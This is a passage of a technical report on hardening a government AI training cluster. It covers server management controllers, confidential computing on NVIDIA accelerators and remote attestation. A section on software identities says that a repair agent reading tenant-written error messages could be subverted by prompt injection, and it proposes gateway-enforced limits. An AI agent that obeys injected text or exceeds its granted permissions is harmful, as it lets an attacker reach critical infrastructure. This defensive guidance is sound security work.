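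An older protocol called IPMI causes much of this exposure. Its login procedure sends a hash of the password to anyone who asks, who can then test guesses offline. The weakness has been public since 2013, but it is part of the protocol's design, so a firmware update cannot remove it without breaking compatibility. Plumb (2026) reports in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* that the security company Lava found 36,872 BMCs that answered IPMI requests from the internet, and that 24,650 of them gave out hashes. A separate scan by runZero found a similar number, between 23,000 and 25,000.

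The operator should switch off IPMI over the network, along with Telnet and unencrypted web access. Plumb notes that IPMI and the newer Redfish interface often share passwords, so an attacker who recovers one through IPMI can use it on Redfish too.

Changing default passwords matters even when the manufacturer gives each server a different one. Lava estimated that an eight-GPU server could find a Supermicro factory password from its hash in about an hour, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Server Management Interfaces Are Exposing Passwords To Anyone*. Adding four random letters or digits would lengthen that search to almost 1,700 years, because each one multiplies the time by 62. Each BMC should have its own password, so that a leaked password exposes only one server.

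Redfish is the better interface for normal work. The standard is maintained by DMTF, which also publishes SPDM. Redfish sends commands over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that websites use, and defines three basic roles. An Administrator can do everything, an Operator can control the server but not manage other people's accounts, and a ReadOnly user can only view information. A monitoring tool needs only the ReadOnly role. Redfish still needs patching and isolation, because the AMI flaw was in a Redfish interface.

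HTTPS normally authenticates only the machine that receives the connection. With mutual certificate authentication, the management tool also has to present a certificate, so a stolen password is no longer enough to gain access. If the certificates last a year, the operator has to renew about eight a day across 3,072 BMCs. Software should renew them and stagger the expiry dates, because staff could lose access to the whole cluster if every certificate expired at once.

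Operators also need to close or restrict the internal link between the host and the BMC, because anyone who takes over the host may otherwise be able to take over the BMC. Some servers can switch the link off, and others can restrict it to harmless requests such as reading a temperature. Some repair and update tools that run on the host will then stop working, so staff must do those jobs over the management network.

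The BMC should accept only signed firmware, and a root of trust should measure that firmware at start-up where the hardware supports it. Ivanov also advises downloading firmware only from the manufacturer and comparing its hash with the published one before installing it.

The BMC should send its logs to a separate system straight away, because an intruder with full control of the BMC can erase the local copy. The most useful entries are new accounts, firmware updates, changed settings and remote restarts. If the logs stop arriving, that should also trigger an alert.

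### How people log in

Both federal baselines require multi-factor authentication for privileged accounts, but some methods are easy to phish. An attacker can use a fake login page to collect a password and a six-digit code, then use both within seconds. A Personal Identity Verification (PIV) card, the standard federal identity card, signs a new challenge at each login, so the attacker gets nothing reusable. An accelerator does the same with its identity key. Security keys based on the FIDO2 standard offer similar protection against phishing.

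Many BMCs and switches cannot read a PIV card. The gateway can check the card instead and then connect to the BMC with its own short-lived certificate. This only works if the BMC refuses connections from anywhere else. Routing access this way also makes the gateway one of the most valuable targets for an attacker, so the staff who maintain it should be subject to the same controls as the people who use it.

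Just-in-time access reduces what a thief can do with a stolen account. An administrator has no special rights by default and requests them for one task, on named servers, for a limited time. Ten administrator accounts with permanent rights expose 1,680 hours of privileged access a week. If each administrator instead made three one-hour requests a week, the total would fall to 30 hours, and each request would cover only a few servers.

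The operator also needs a way to reach the BMCs when the gateway fails. A sealed emergency account on each BMC is enough, provided that opening the password store requires two people and triggers an alert, and that the operator changes the password afterwards.

### Two-person approval

The dual authorisation control in SP 800-53, AC-3(2), requires two authorised people to approve whichever commands the agency lists. Neither federal baseline includes it, so an agency that wants it has to add it. Thiergart and colleagues call for dual authorisation in critical operations on the most sensitive models.

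For this cluster, the list should include installing firmware, changing signing keys or trusted certificates, creating administrator accounts, altering the logging system, and opening a route into the management network. Cutting off a suspicious server should not be on it, because delaying that step helps the attacker.

A BMC normally accepts commands from any account with enough privilege, so the gateway has to enforce two-person approval. One person submits the exact firmware hash and the list of servers, another approves them, and the gateway carries out only that request. Approval by email would not count, because the first person could still run the command without it. Approval from a second account belonging to the same person would not count either.

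### Identities for software and AI agents

Monitoring tools, update systems and repair scripts often share one powerful account, so the logs cannot show which program issued a command. Each program should have its own short-lived certificate and only the rights its task requires.

AI agents, which Guo and Tomlinson class as insiders, need tighter limits because their actions are harder to predict. They can also be misled by text they read. For example, an agent that diagnoses failed jobs has to read error messages, and a tenant can write some of those messages. The tenant could include malicious text that overrides the agent's instructions, an attack Guo and Tomlinson call prompt injection.

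A repair agent could have permission to read sensor data, take a server out of service and restart it, but not to install new firmware, create accounts or edit logs. The gateway should enforce these limits, since instructions in the agent's prompt are not a security control. The gateway can also limit how quickly the agent acts. An agent limited to ten restarts an hour would need more than four days to restart the whole cluster, which gives staff time to notice.

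An AI agent should not be the second approver for a firmware change. Two copies of the same model could make the same mistake or be misled by the same malicious text, so their agreement is weak evidence that the change is safe.

### Keeping repairs fast

These controls slow down repairs, and large clusters need repairs every day. How much the delay matters depends mostly on whether jobs can continue without the failed server.

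Suppose eight servers fail each day and each waits two hours for approval. If the other servers keep working, the cluster loses 128 of its 196,608 daily accelerator-hours, or less than 0.1%. But if one job uses the whole cluster and stops at every failure, the cluster would lose 131,072 accelerator-hours, two-thirds of the day. The operator would then soon face pressure to drop the approvals.

One person, or an automated tool, should be able to replace a failed server with a spare that already has approved firmware, so that the job can continue while the broken server waits for its two approvals. Two people can also approve a firmware release once, after a trial on a few servers, and let the update system install that exact image wherever a repair needs it. They would need to approve again only if the image changed.

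### What an assessor should test

Written policies are weak evidence here because most of these settings can change after an update or a reset. An assessor should ask the operator to demonstrate the current settings.

| Test | Passing result | Control, and which baseline includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reach the BMCs, DPU controllers and switches from inside a tenant's job | Nothing answers | SC-7, both |
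| Try to reach one BMC from another | Nothing answers | SC-7, both |
| Try to create a BMC account as an administrator of the host | The BMC refuses | AC-3, both |
| Scan the management network for IPMI and Telnet | Nothing answers | CM-7, both |
| Log in with the factory password | The login fails | IA-5, both |
| Log in with a valid password but no client certificate | The login fails | IA-3(1), neither |
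| Offer the BMC an altered firmware image | The BMC refuses | SI-7(15), high only |
| Request a firmware change with one approver, then with two accounts of the same person | The gateway blocks both | AC-3(2), neither |
| Use a repair agent's credentials to create an account | The gateway refuses and logs the attempt | AC-6, both |
| Erase a test BMC's local log | The separate system still has the entries | AU-9(2), high only |

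As with the acceptance tests, the assessor should first check that the test works, by confirming that the scanner can find a BMC from the administrators' gateway. The operator should repeat the firmware test after every BMC update, and repeat the network tests after cutting and restoring power to a sample of servers.

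## Keeping the host from reading accelerator memory

Strict account rules limit who can take over a host, but anyone who does can read the model weights, the users' prompts and the answers. Confidential computing, which has no equivalent in conventional hardening, prevents this by running the job in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and extending that protection to the accelerators.

### One batch of data, with the mode off and on

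Suppose a server in the example cluster has to answer 32 questions about benefit claims, using files on its drives. The files pass through host memory to the accelerators, which exchange partial results as they run the model. The accelerators then send the answers back to the host.

| Where the data is | Ordinary settings | Confidential computing on an NVIDIA Blackwell server |
|---|---|---|
| On the drive | Encrypted with the drive's own key | Encrypted with a key the host does not have |
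| Between drive and host | Plain | Encrypted |
| In host memory | Plain | Encrypted |
| Inside the host processor | Plain | Plain, but out of reach of other software |
| Between host and accelerator | Plain | Encrypted |
| In accelerator memory | Plain, and open to the host | Plain, but closed to the host |
| Between accelerators | Plain | Encrypted |
| Returning to the host | Plain | Encrypted |

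The self-encrypting drives in these servers do not protect files from the host, because they decrypt whatever they send to it. The protected job has to encrypt its own files, or the host can read them before the protection begins.

Verma and Drean (2026) explain in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that accelerator memory holds unencrypted data even when confidential computing mode is on. The memory sits in the same package as the processor, and the accelerator blocks the host from reading it.

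### How the parts work together

The protection starts in the host's processor. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP) encrypt the memory of a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, and protect that memory against tampering. The hypervisor, the software that controls the virtual machine, never has the encryption keys. An operator who runs jobs directly on the host's operating system would have to move them into virtual machines to use either one of these technologies.

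The accelerator has its own confidential mode. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the driver in the virtual machine and the firmware in the accelerator use SPDM to agree on an encryption key. In this mode, the accelerator also closes its debugging port and gives the BMC only basic health data. Someone with a stolen BMC password could still cut the power but could not read the weights through the BMC.

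By default, the accelerator cannot reach the virtual machine's private memory, so data takes a detour through a shared area of host memory called a bounce buffer:

1. The driver encrypts the batch and places it in the bounce buffer. The host can see the buffer but not the key.
2. The accelerator copies the encrypted batch over PCIe, the connection between the processor and the devices in a server.
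3. The accelerator checks that nobody has altered or replayed the batch, then decrypts it into its own memory.
4. The answers return through the bounce buffer in the same way.

The encryption method, AES-GCM, combines the key with a counter that changes for every message. Identical prompts therefore produce different encrypted data on the connection, and an old message sent again fails the authentication check.

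The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) limits which parts of host memory each device can reach, but it does not stop the host from reading an accelerator's memory. The hypervisor normally sets the IOMMU's rules. TDX and SEV-SNP add a restriction that the hypervisor cannot lift, which confines devices to memory the virtual machine has marked as shared.

The IOMMU is worth using even when confidential computing is off, because without it a compromised network card could read the host's memory. Some operators relax or disable it to improve speed, so an assessor should ask for its setting on all 1,024 hosts.

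Two PCIe standards can remove the bounce buffer. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) has the hardware at each end of the connection encrypt the traffic. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets a virtual machine check a device and admit it to the trusted area. The device can then read the virtual machine's private memory directly. The processor and the accelerator must support both standards, and any PCIe switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic.

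Nertney and Mandakolathur list TDISP and IDE as an option for Blackwell. However, Asad and Grunseid (2026) report in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their Blackwell server in June 2026. Verma and Drean expect the bounce-buffer overhead to remain until software such as the Linux kernel supports the standards. A buyer should therefore ask for a demonstration on the complete server, because the accelerator's data sheet covers only part of the connection.

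### What current accelerators support

| Accelerator | Protection from the host | Links between accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper (H100, H200) | One accelerator per virtual machine, or all eight in a server | Plain |
| NVIDIA Blackwell (B200, B300) | One to eight accelerators per virtual machine | Encrypted |
| NVIDIA Rubin | Yes | Encryption across the rack |
| AMD MI455X | Yes, with a gap described below | Optional encryption |
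| Google TPU | Google's own hardened platform | Ask Google |

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026) lists the eight-accelerator B200 and B300 servers among the products that support the mode, but does not list the GB300 NVL72 rack. An agency considering that rack should get a written answer on whether it supports the mode before ordering. VentureBeat describes encryption across a whole rack for the newer Rubin generation. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises "Confidential Bare Metal", a term that normally means running without a virtual machine. A buyer should ask which processors and accelerators it covers.

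AMD designed the MI455X accelerator so that a virtual machine need not trust the host, and a 2026 AMD white paper describes the accelerator's optional link encryption. But a malicious hypervisor can undermine some integrity guarantees, according to a footnote in AMD's presentation reported in ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios MI400 System Architecture at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The data and the model stay confidential. The gap would matter more to an agency that directs emergency crews than to one mainly worried about theft.

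Google claims properties "comparable to a typical TEE" for its TPUs. An agency that rents TPUs depends on whatever evidence Google provides for that claim. The agency should also ask Amazon for evidence about Trainium and Microsoft for evidence about Maia.

### Measured slowdowns

Three groups have compared Blackwell servers with the mode on and off. Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential.ai, used eight B200 accelerators. Verma and Drean used eight B300s, the accelerator in the example cluster, and mostly ran each test once. NVIDIA tested a B300 server. All three groups used Intel TDX, so their results may not apply to servers with AMD processors.

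The table gives the throughput lost in each test. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.

| Work | Accelerators | Model and load | Loss | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, unmodified software | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, 64 requests at once | 39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference, adapted software | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, 1 to 32 requests | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
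| Inference, long answers | 8 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests, 2,048 tokens per answer | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference, short answers | 8 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests, 256 tokens per answer | 14% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference, adapted software | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, 4 to 256 requests | 1% to 7.5% | NVIDIA |
| Training, 16-bit numbers | 8 B200 | A model with 41 billion weights | 12% | Asad and Grunseid |
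| Training, 8-bit numbers | 8 B200 | The same model | 19% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Further training of all weights | 8 B300 | Llama 3.3 70B | 21% | Verma and Drean |
| Further training of a small add-on | 8 B300 | Llama 3.3 70B | 30% | Verma and Drean |

(Asad and Grunseid report that training steps took 13% and 24% longer. The table converts these figures to lost throughput.)

Across NVIDIA's fourteen settings, the average performance loss was 3.9%, and only two settings did as well as its headline figure of 98% of normal performance. NVIDIA has a reason to publish low losses because it sells the hardware. Verma and Drean's company, Tinfoil, also has an interest in the technology, since it runs every model it serves with the mode on, yet it reported some of the largest losses.

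If the whole example cluster ran work like the 21% case, the agency would lose the output of 1,720 accelerators, or 215 servers. At NVIDIA's worst inference result, it would lose the output of 614 accelerators. Both estimates assume that each job fits inside one server, as it did in the tests.

### Why transfers cost so much

The accelerator does arithmetic at almost its normal speed because the data in its memory is unencrypted. The delays come from moving data and commands in and out of the accelerator.

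Verma and Drean measured an accelerator copying data from host memory at about 56 gigabytes per second with the mode off. With it on, the same method reached only 4 to 11 gigabytes per second, because a processor core has to encrypt the data in software. Adding cores doesn't help because, as Asad and Grunseid found, only about one core at a time encrypts data for each accelerator.

If the 2 TB model used earlier is split evenly across eight accelerators, each receives 250 GB, which takes 4.5 seconds to load at 56 GB per second and 25 seconds at 10. The difference would be negligible for a service that loads the model once a week, but a service that keeps swapping models would incur the delay at every swap. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested model swapping on one H100 and found throughput 45% to 70% higher with the mode off,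 which means that turning it on reduced throughput by 31% to 41%.

Small commands add up too. Asad and Grunseid measured an extra 12.3 microseconds for each command the host sent to a single accelerator. One program sent about 185 commands for each step of an answer:

185 × 12.3 microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds

Each step took 4.5 milliseconds with the mode off and 6.8 with it on, which matches the calculation. The remedy is to record a sequence of commands once and replay it with a single command. In a synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

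The 39% loss in the table has another cause. The host normally copies each token's result back while the accelerator starts on the next token, but with the mode on, the program stopped and waited for the copy. Adapted software gives the copying to a separate worker so the main program can continue. An operator should therefore check whether the inference software has this change before blaming the hardware for a large slowdown.

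Encrypting the links between accelerators causes much of the remaining slowdown. On four B200s, encryption reduced the speed of large transfers by 11% to 18% and increased the time for a small write from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. This slows training because the accelerators constantly combine their results. Short answers are also affected, because processing the prompt involves heavy traffic between accelerators and there are few later tokens to spread the delay over.

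Asad and Grunseid attribute the training slowdown entirely to encrypted communication. Verma and Drean found a similar delay per exchange on Hopper, which does not encrypt these links, so they suspect a fixed set-up delay in NVIDIA's firmware. If they are right, fewer, larger exchanges should help. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) likewise suggests adjusting how much data each exchange carries.

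Training across several servers could be much slower than any of these tests. Each accelerator's network card can normally move 100 gigabytes per second directly to and from the accelerator's memory. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential computing blocks this direct path, so the data has to go through the host and the bounce buffer. That route carries about 10 gigabytes per second, so an accelerator could use only a tenth of its network card's capacity. They did not measure the effect on a real job, and an agency should measure it before using confidential computing for a large training run.

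### What the SL5 draft would change

On Blackwell, protecting the data still depends on the host's processor. The virtual machine holds the key it shares with the accelerator and handles unencrypted data inside the processor. If an attacker defeats TDX or SEV-SNP, for example with equipment on the memory bus, the accelerator's own protections may not keep the data secret.

Thiergart and colleagues want to remove this dependence. Their draft uses three controls from SP 800-53.

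| Control | Federal baselines | What the SL5 draft requires | Blackwell today |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC-49, hardware separation | Neither | The accelerator blocks the host, and no host administrator can override it | Isolation depends on the host processor's TEE |
| SC-8(1), encryption in transit | Both | Accelerators encrypt the links between them, and data stays encrypted all the way from its source to the accelerator | NVLink is encrypted, but data is plain inside the host processor |
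| SI-7(15), code authentication | High only | The accelerator runs only signed code, down to each operation in the model | The accelerator checks its firmware, but checks on other code depend on the host processor's TEE |

SC-8(1) does not mention links between chips, so an agency could meet it by encrypting only its networks. An agency that wants encrypted accelerator links should name them in the security plan.

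Even if every operation is signed, a compromised host could run approved operations in an unapproved order and so move weights into an area meant for answers. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. They suggest that firmware could check the order of the operations, or that the developer could combine many operations into one larger program and verify that it does not leak data. Their draft leaves open whether either defence is feasible for training.

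Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, comes closer to what the draft requires. It removes the host's processor from the trusted parts altogether. In a design of this kind, a batch would go through these steps:

1. The owner encrypts the data and the model for a particular accelerator, and the host passes them on without being able to read them.
2. The accelerator closes part of its memory to the host, then decrypts the data there.
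3. The firmware checks that the operations match the approved sequence.
4. The accelerator encrypts the answers before it lets the host read that memory again.

A host administrator could still withhold the data or switch the machine off, but breaking into the host's processor would no longer expose the weights. The purchase restrictions on Huawei make Ascend an unlikely choice for a US agency, so the design is mainly useful as a list of features to request from other manufacturers.

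### Whether to turn it on

An agency that owns the building, the servers and the model has good reasons to leave confidential computing off. It has no outside landlord to guard against, and turning the feature on would take away computing time and the direct path between servers. Engineers would also lose the accelerator's performance counters, which they use to find slow code. NVIDIA disables the counters in this mode because their readings could reveal what a job is doing.

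The mode does not stop a user who has permission to export the weights from exporting them. Ruiloba Portilla notes that researchers have broken hardware security features before, and that manufacturers cannot patch flaws in the hardware itself.

The argument for turning on confidential computing is that the owner of the servers can't assume everyone who runs them is trustworthy. Guo and Tomlinson warn that employees, contractors and administrators could steal or sabotage models, and describe confidential computing as protection against the data centre's own operators. With the mode off, an orchestrator administrator, or anyone with that person's password, might be able to read everything in the example cluster's 2,360 TB of accelerator memory.

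This protection depends on who controls the decryption keys. If the host's administrators can also approve the software inside the virtual machine, they can approve a version that copies out the weights. A separate team should therefore approve that software, and release the keys only after checking that confidential computing mode is on. The team should also check that NVIDIA's developer setting, CC-DevTools, is off, because it keeps the encryption but turns the performance counters back on.

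For inference on a sensitive model, the insider argument is stronger, because the job often fits in one server and adapted software usually keeps the slowdown to a few per cent. For training across many servers, most single-owner agencies should leave the mode off until direct transfers work with it. Meanwhile, they can rely on strict account controls and two-person approval, and require TDISP support in their next contract. An agency that expects a hostile state to recruit its staff might reasonably turn the mode on now and accept the slowdown.

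The agency could turn the mode on in the 128 servers that answer users' questions and leave it off in the 896 that train models. If the mode reduced performance by 3%, the agency would lose the computing capacity of 31 accelerators.

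## Verifying a server before giving it models or data

A conventional key service gives a decryption key to any server that presents the right password or certificate, but neither shows what firmware the server is running. In an AI cluster, that key may unlock the model weights, so the team that holds it should use remote attestation before releasing the key. In remote attestation, the server's chips send signed reports of their state to another machine.

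*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines three roles. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier assesses that evidence, and the relying party uses the result to make a decision. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published the document as informational, so it is not a standard. In one of its examples, a service releases the key to an encrypted machine-learning model. The attesters in the example cluster are the protected virtual machine on a server and its eight accelerators, the verifier is a separate machine, and the relying party is the key service.

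### From a random number to a decryption key

The model's owner encrypts the weights and gives the key service the key, with conditions for releasing it. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* divides the whole process into twelve steps. On server 417, the central part would go as follows:

1. The virtual machine starts and asks the key service for the key.
2. The verifier sends a fresh random number.
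3. The host processor signs a report on the virtual machine, and each accelerator signs a report on its own firmware and settings. All nine reports cover the random number.
4. The verifier checks the signatures and certificates, asks whether the makers have revoked any certificate, and confirms the random number.
5. It compares the measurements with the reference values and applies its policy, which might require debugging to be off.
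6. The verifier signs its result. The key service checks that signature and applies a policy of its own.
7. The key service sends the key over an encrypted connection, and the virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory.

There are two policies because the verifier checks whether the server is in a known state, while the key service, as the relying party, decides whether that state is good enough for a given model. The key service could accept a server for a public model and refuse it for a sensitive one. *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, also describes this division between verifier and relying party.

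Accounts differ on what happens inside the server if the check fails. Asad and Grunseid write that the accelerator withholds its session keys until the checks succeed. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the user instead chooses, after a successful check, whether to switch the accelerator to its ready state. If software on the server makes that choice, an intruder could alter the software to skip the check. The operator should therefore rely on the key service outside the server to withhold its keys if the check fails.

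### A server with one outdated accelerator

If a technician replaces one of a server's accelerators with a spare whose firmware is one release old, the spare starts normally because the maker signed that release.

| Item in the result | The other seven | Accelerator 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and random number | Correct | Correct |
| Certificate | Valid | Valid |
| Secure boot | On | On |
| Measurements against the maker's values for the installed version | Match | Match |
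| Firmware version | Current | One release old |
| Policy that accepts any version with matching values | Pass | Pass |
| Policy that names the approved version | Pass | Fail |

The old firmware can match because NVIDIA's verifier reads the version numbers from the report and fetches the reference values for those versions, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. The accelerator passes as long as NVIDIA still publishes valid values for the old release. To reject the old firmware, the operator has to name the approved version in the policy or keep a local store of reference values for approved versions only.

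Intel (2026) publishes a policy of this kind for its own verification service. In a sample result from its documentation, one accelerator passes and another fails because its versions do not match the reference files. The overall result is a failure, but the operator can use the separate entries to decide which accelerator to quarantine.

With the stricter policy, the key service refuses server 417. The weights stay encrypted on its drives, and the orchestrator starts the job on a spare server. Staff then update the accelerators and run the check again. The update takes about 11 minutes, based on NVIDIA's figure for the previous accelerator model, so the eight accelerators lose about 1.5 accelerator-hours in total. The job could in principle run on the other seven accelerators, but software that splits a model eight ways would need a new configuration.

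### What the vendors' services check

According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a GPU attestation result covers the report's signature and random number, the certificates and their revocation status, the driver and start-up firmware, secure boot, and whether debugging is on. It does not cover the server's BMC, DPUs or drives, so passing results for eight accelerators cover only 8 of the server's 46 firmware images.

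Intel's Trust Authority service combines this result with a report on the virtual machine and the host processor. Intel recommends the combined check because an accelerator depends on the host processor's trusted execution environment. However, one of Intel's sample results shows that the service issued a signed token even though it rated the processor's firmware "OutOfDate" and listed six security advisories. A key service that checked only the accelerators' overall result would release the key to that server.

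| Service | Where the check runs | What it needs from outside |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service | NVIDIA's cloud | NVIDIA's verdict |
| NVIDIA local verifier | On site | Live reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA Trust Outpost | On site | Copies of the same data, and an agreement with NVIDIA |
| Intel Trust Authority | Intel's service, which normally forwards accelerator reports to NVIDIA | Verdicts from both companies |
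| Trustee (open source) | Wherever the operator installs it | Reference values and revocation data that the operator supplies |

Intel lists the H100 and B200 as tested accelerators and notes that others may work. The example cluster uses the B300, which isn't on the list, so the agency should ask for a demonstration. Intel's C client also requires confidential computing mode to be on. An agency that leaves the mode off for training needs another way to collect reports, such as SPDM requests from the BMC, and should confirm that the accelerator supports that method.

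In a cluster with several makes of accelerator, each maker's evidence may need its own checking software. *TrustMee* (2026) proposes that each device supply the code to check its own evidence. The operator would still have to approve that code, because a compromised device could supply code that always passes it. A common format for the results is closer to practical use, because the key service can then apply one policy to every make.

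### Running a verifier without an internet connection

NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that the local verifier compares the values on site but still contacts NVIDIA for reference values and revocation status. It therefore does not solve the problem for an air-gapped site, which has no connection to outside networks. Trust Outpost stores the reference values and revocation status locally, and NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes it as suitable for air-gapped systems.

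The other choice is Trustee, which NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes as a key service, a verifier and a store of reference values. By default, Trustee denies requests without valid evidence. NVIDIA leaves production deployment to the open-source project that maintains Trustee, so the agency would have to secure and support the installation itself.

An isolated site could manage its reference values in five steps:

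1. On a connected machine, staff download the signed reference files for every approved version. IETF documentation shows that NVIDIA's public service has files for GPUs, NVLink switches and network cards.
2. They check the signatures and record a hash of each file.
3. Two people approve the files, because a false reference value would approve malicious firmware.
4. Staff carry the files to the isolated network on controlled media and load them into the store.
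5. They test the verifier with one server that should pass and one that should fail.

Few files are needed, because identical accelerators on the same version share them. Host processors can need more work. In the procedure for AMD processors in Anjuna's *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment*, staff generate a description of the certificates each host needs, download the certificates on a connected machine and copy them back. They also import AMD's revocation list, which Anjuna's software consults at every check.

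Certificate revocation is harder to check offline than reference values are. NVIDIA's online check includes a random number to prove the answer is new, and a stored answer cannot contain a number chosen later. The site therefore needs its own limit on the age of revocation data. If staff import the data every seven days, the verifier could accept a revoked certificate for up to a week, plus the time needed to carry the data in.

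Certificates on the reference files also expire. In Intel's sample, the certificates for the accelerator's start-up firmware and driver expire in October and December 2027, while the device's own certificate expires in the year 9999. If an isolated site forgot to import new files, none of its servers might be able to obtain a key.

Firmware updates can cause the same failure. If staff updated the whole cluster before loading the new reference values, all 8,192 accelerators would fail their next check. They should add the new values first, update the servers, and then delete the old values by a fixed date. Until they delete them, a server that returns to the old firmware will still pass.

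A common file format would make this work easier to automate. The IETF is developing one called CoRIM, which *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* still listed as a draft in March 2026. NVIDIA's files can use either CoRIM or an older format, so the site's software should support both.

### The vendor as judge of its own product

NVIDIA designs the accelerator, certifies its identity key, signs its firmware and publishes the reference values. If an agency uses NVIDIA's cloud service, NVIDIA also decides whether the accelerator passes the check. The title of NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends this option. The recommendation has some basis, since NVIDIA has the latest revocation data and its engineers know the product best. But an outage at NVIDIA could stop an agency's jobs, because Intel's service can't issue a token for a combined check without NVIDIA's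 result. An outside company can also see from the reports which firmware the agency runs, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that such information can help an attacker choose a target.

Running the verifier on site removes the outage risk and keeps the reports private. The check is still not independent of NVIDIA, which supplies the certificates and reference values. An attacker who stole the relevant NVIDIA signing keys could make malicious firmware pass wherever the verifier runs.

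Outside researchers can examine only part of the system. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, reports that NVIDIA's public accounts conflict on which processor inside the chip produces the attestation report. The researchers also found that the host could still read 1,042 register fields on an H100 in confidential mode, and that there is no public documentation of what most registers do. A user on NVIDIA's developer forum asked, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* When the security firm CENSUS tested Intel processors with H100 accelerators, it used Intel's and NVIDIA's own verification services.

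A federal agency that owns its cluster should still run the verifier itself, mainly to control the policy and the approved versions. It can keep recorded hashes of the reference files to detect later changes to the published files. For unclassified systems, the agency could compare a sample of its verdicts with those from NVIDIA's cloud service. Any disagreement would expose a mistake in the local verifier, but the comparison would provide only weak evidence about the chip. To assess the chip, the agency needs an independent evaluation of the hardware and firmware, which it should request before purchase.

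### Genuine reports from the wrong machine

Suppose an attacker controls server 417 and has altered its firmware. In a relay attack, the attacker forwards the verifier's random number to server 418, which is clean, and returns server 418's reports. The signatures, measurements and random number are all correct, but the reports describe the wrong machine.

One defence is to tie the report to the key delivery. The virtual machine creates a new key pair and puts the public key in its signed report, as in Intel's sample result. The key service encrypts the model's key with that public key. Server 417 then receives an encrypted key that only the virtual machine on server 418 can decrypt.

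*PRA-TLS* (2026) describes another method, in which two trusted environments on the same machine derive the same secret key. One encrypts the verifier's random number with that key, and the other tries to decrypt it. If an attacker has relayed the request to a different machine, the keys differ and decryption fails. The method links only software on the host processor, so the accelerators need a separate check.

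The operator should also compare the identities in the reports with the asset inventory. A manufacturer's certificate shows that an accelerator is genuine, but not that it is the one listed in the inventory. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that owners issue their own endorsements for their devices. The policy for server 417 can then require the eight accelerators that the inventory lists for that server.

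A single result can also combine reports from chips that are not connected to each other. Intel's software collects evidence from the processor and the accelerators independently, so genuine reports from both do not prove that they are connected. The virtual machine should therefore confirm that each accelerator report comes from the device at the other end of its encrypted SPDM session. The verifier can rely on this check because the processor's report includes a measurement of the software that performs it. *C8s* (2026), a design for protected jobs under Kubernetes, puts the accelerators' evidence in the server's combined report and treats the processor as the trust anchor. An attacker who defeats the processor's protection could therefore also pair it with a false set of accelerators.

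### How often to check again

If a server were checked only at start-up, it would be trusted for weeks without another check during a long training run. The table shows how many false alarms would result from repeating the check on all 8,192 accelerators, if one check in 10,000 fails for a harmless reason such as a timeout.

| Interval | Checks a day | False alerts a day | Average delay before a check can find a change |
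|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 786,432 | 79 | 7.5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 196,608 | 20 | 30 minutes |
| 4 hours | 49,152 | 5 | 2 hours |
| 1 day | 8,192 | 0.8 | 12 hours |

Twenty alerts a day is more than 7,000 a year, enough for staff to start ignoring them. An automatic second check removes most of them. If false failures are independent, two in a row would occur once in 100 million pairs of checks, or about once every 17 months with hourly checks. Failures would not be independent during a network outage, when thousands of checks would fail together, so the verifier should record "no answer" separately from "wrong measurement".

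Hourly checks with one retry are a reasonable starting point. The operator should vary the exact times so an intruder cannot work around them, and should check again after any reset, repair or firmware update. A thief with a fast link could still copy the weights in under a minute, before the next check.

Repeating the check may also miss recent changes because, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, a device can sign values it measured much earlier. A new random number proves that the signature is new, but the accelerator might have taken the measurement at start-up three weeks ago. The operator should ask the manufacturer which values the accelerator remeasures for each report. On the host, Linux can measure programs as it loads them, but *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) notes that administrators have to configure a policy for this. *WarpGuard* (2026) works towards also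 attesting the path a running program takes through processor and GPU code.

A failed re-check cannot take back a key that the server already has, so after a second failure the orchestrator should stop the job, cut the server's network connections and clear the accelerators' memory. Short-lived certificates help if the orchestrator fails to act. For example, if a server must pass a check every hour to get a new certificate, other servers will refuse its connections once it fails a check and its old certificate expires.

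### Accelerators that check one another

In distributed training, each accelerator exchanges data with accelerators on many other servers. If each host authenticates its own accelerators, an intruder on one host can introduce a fake one and receive part of the model's data.

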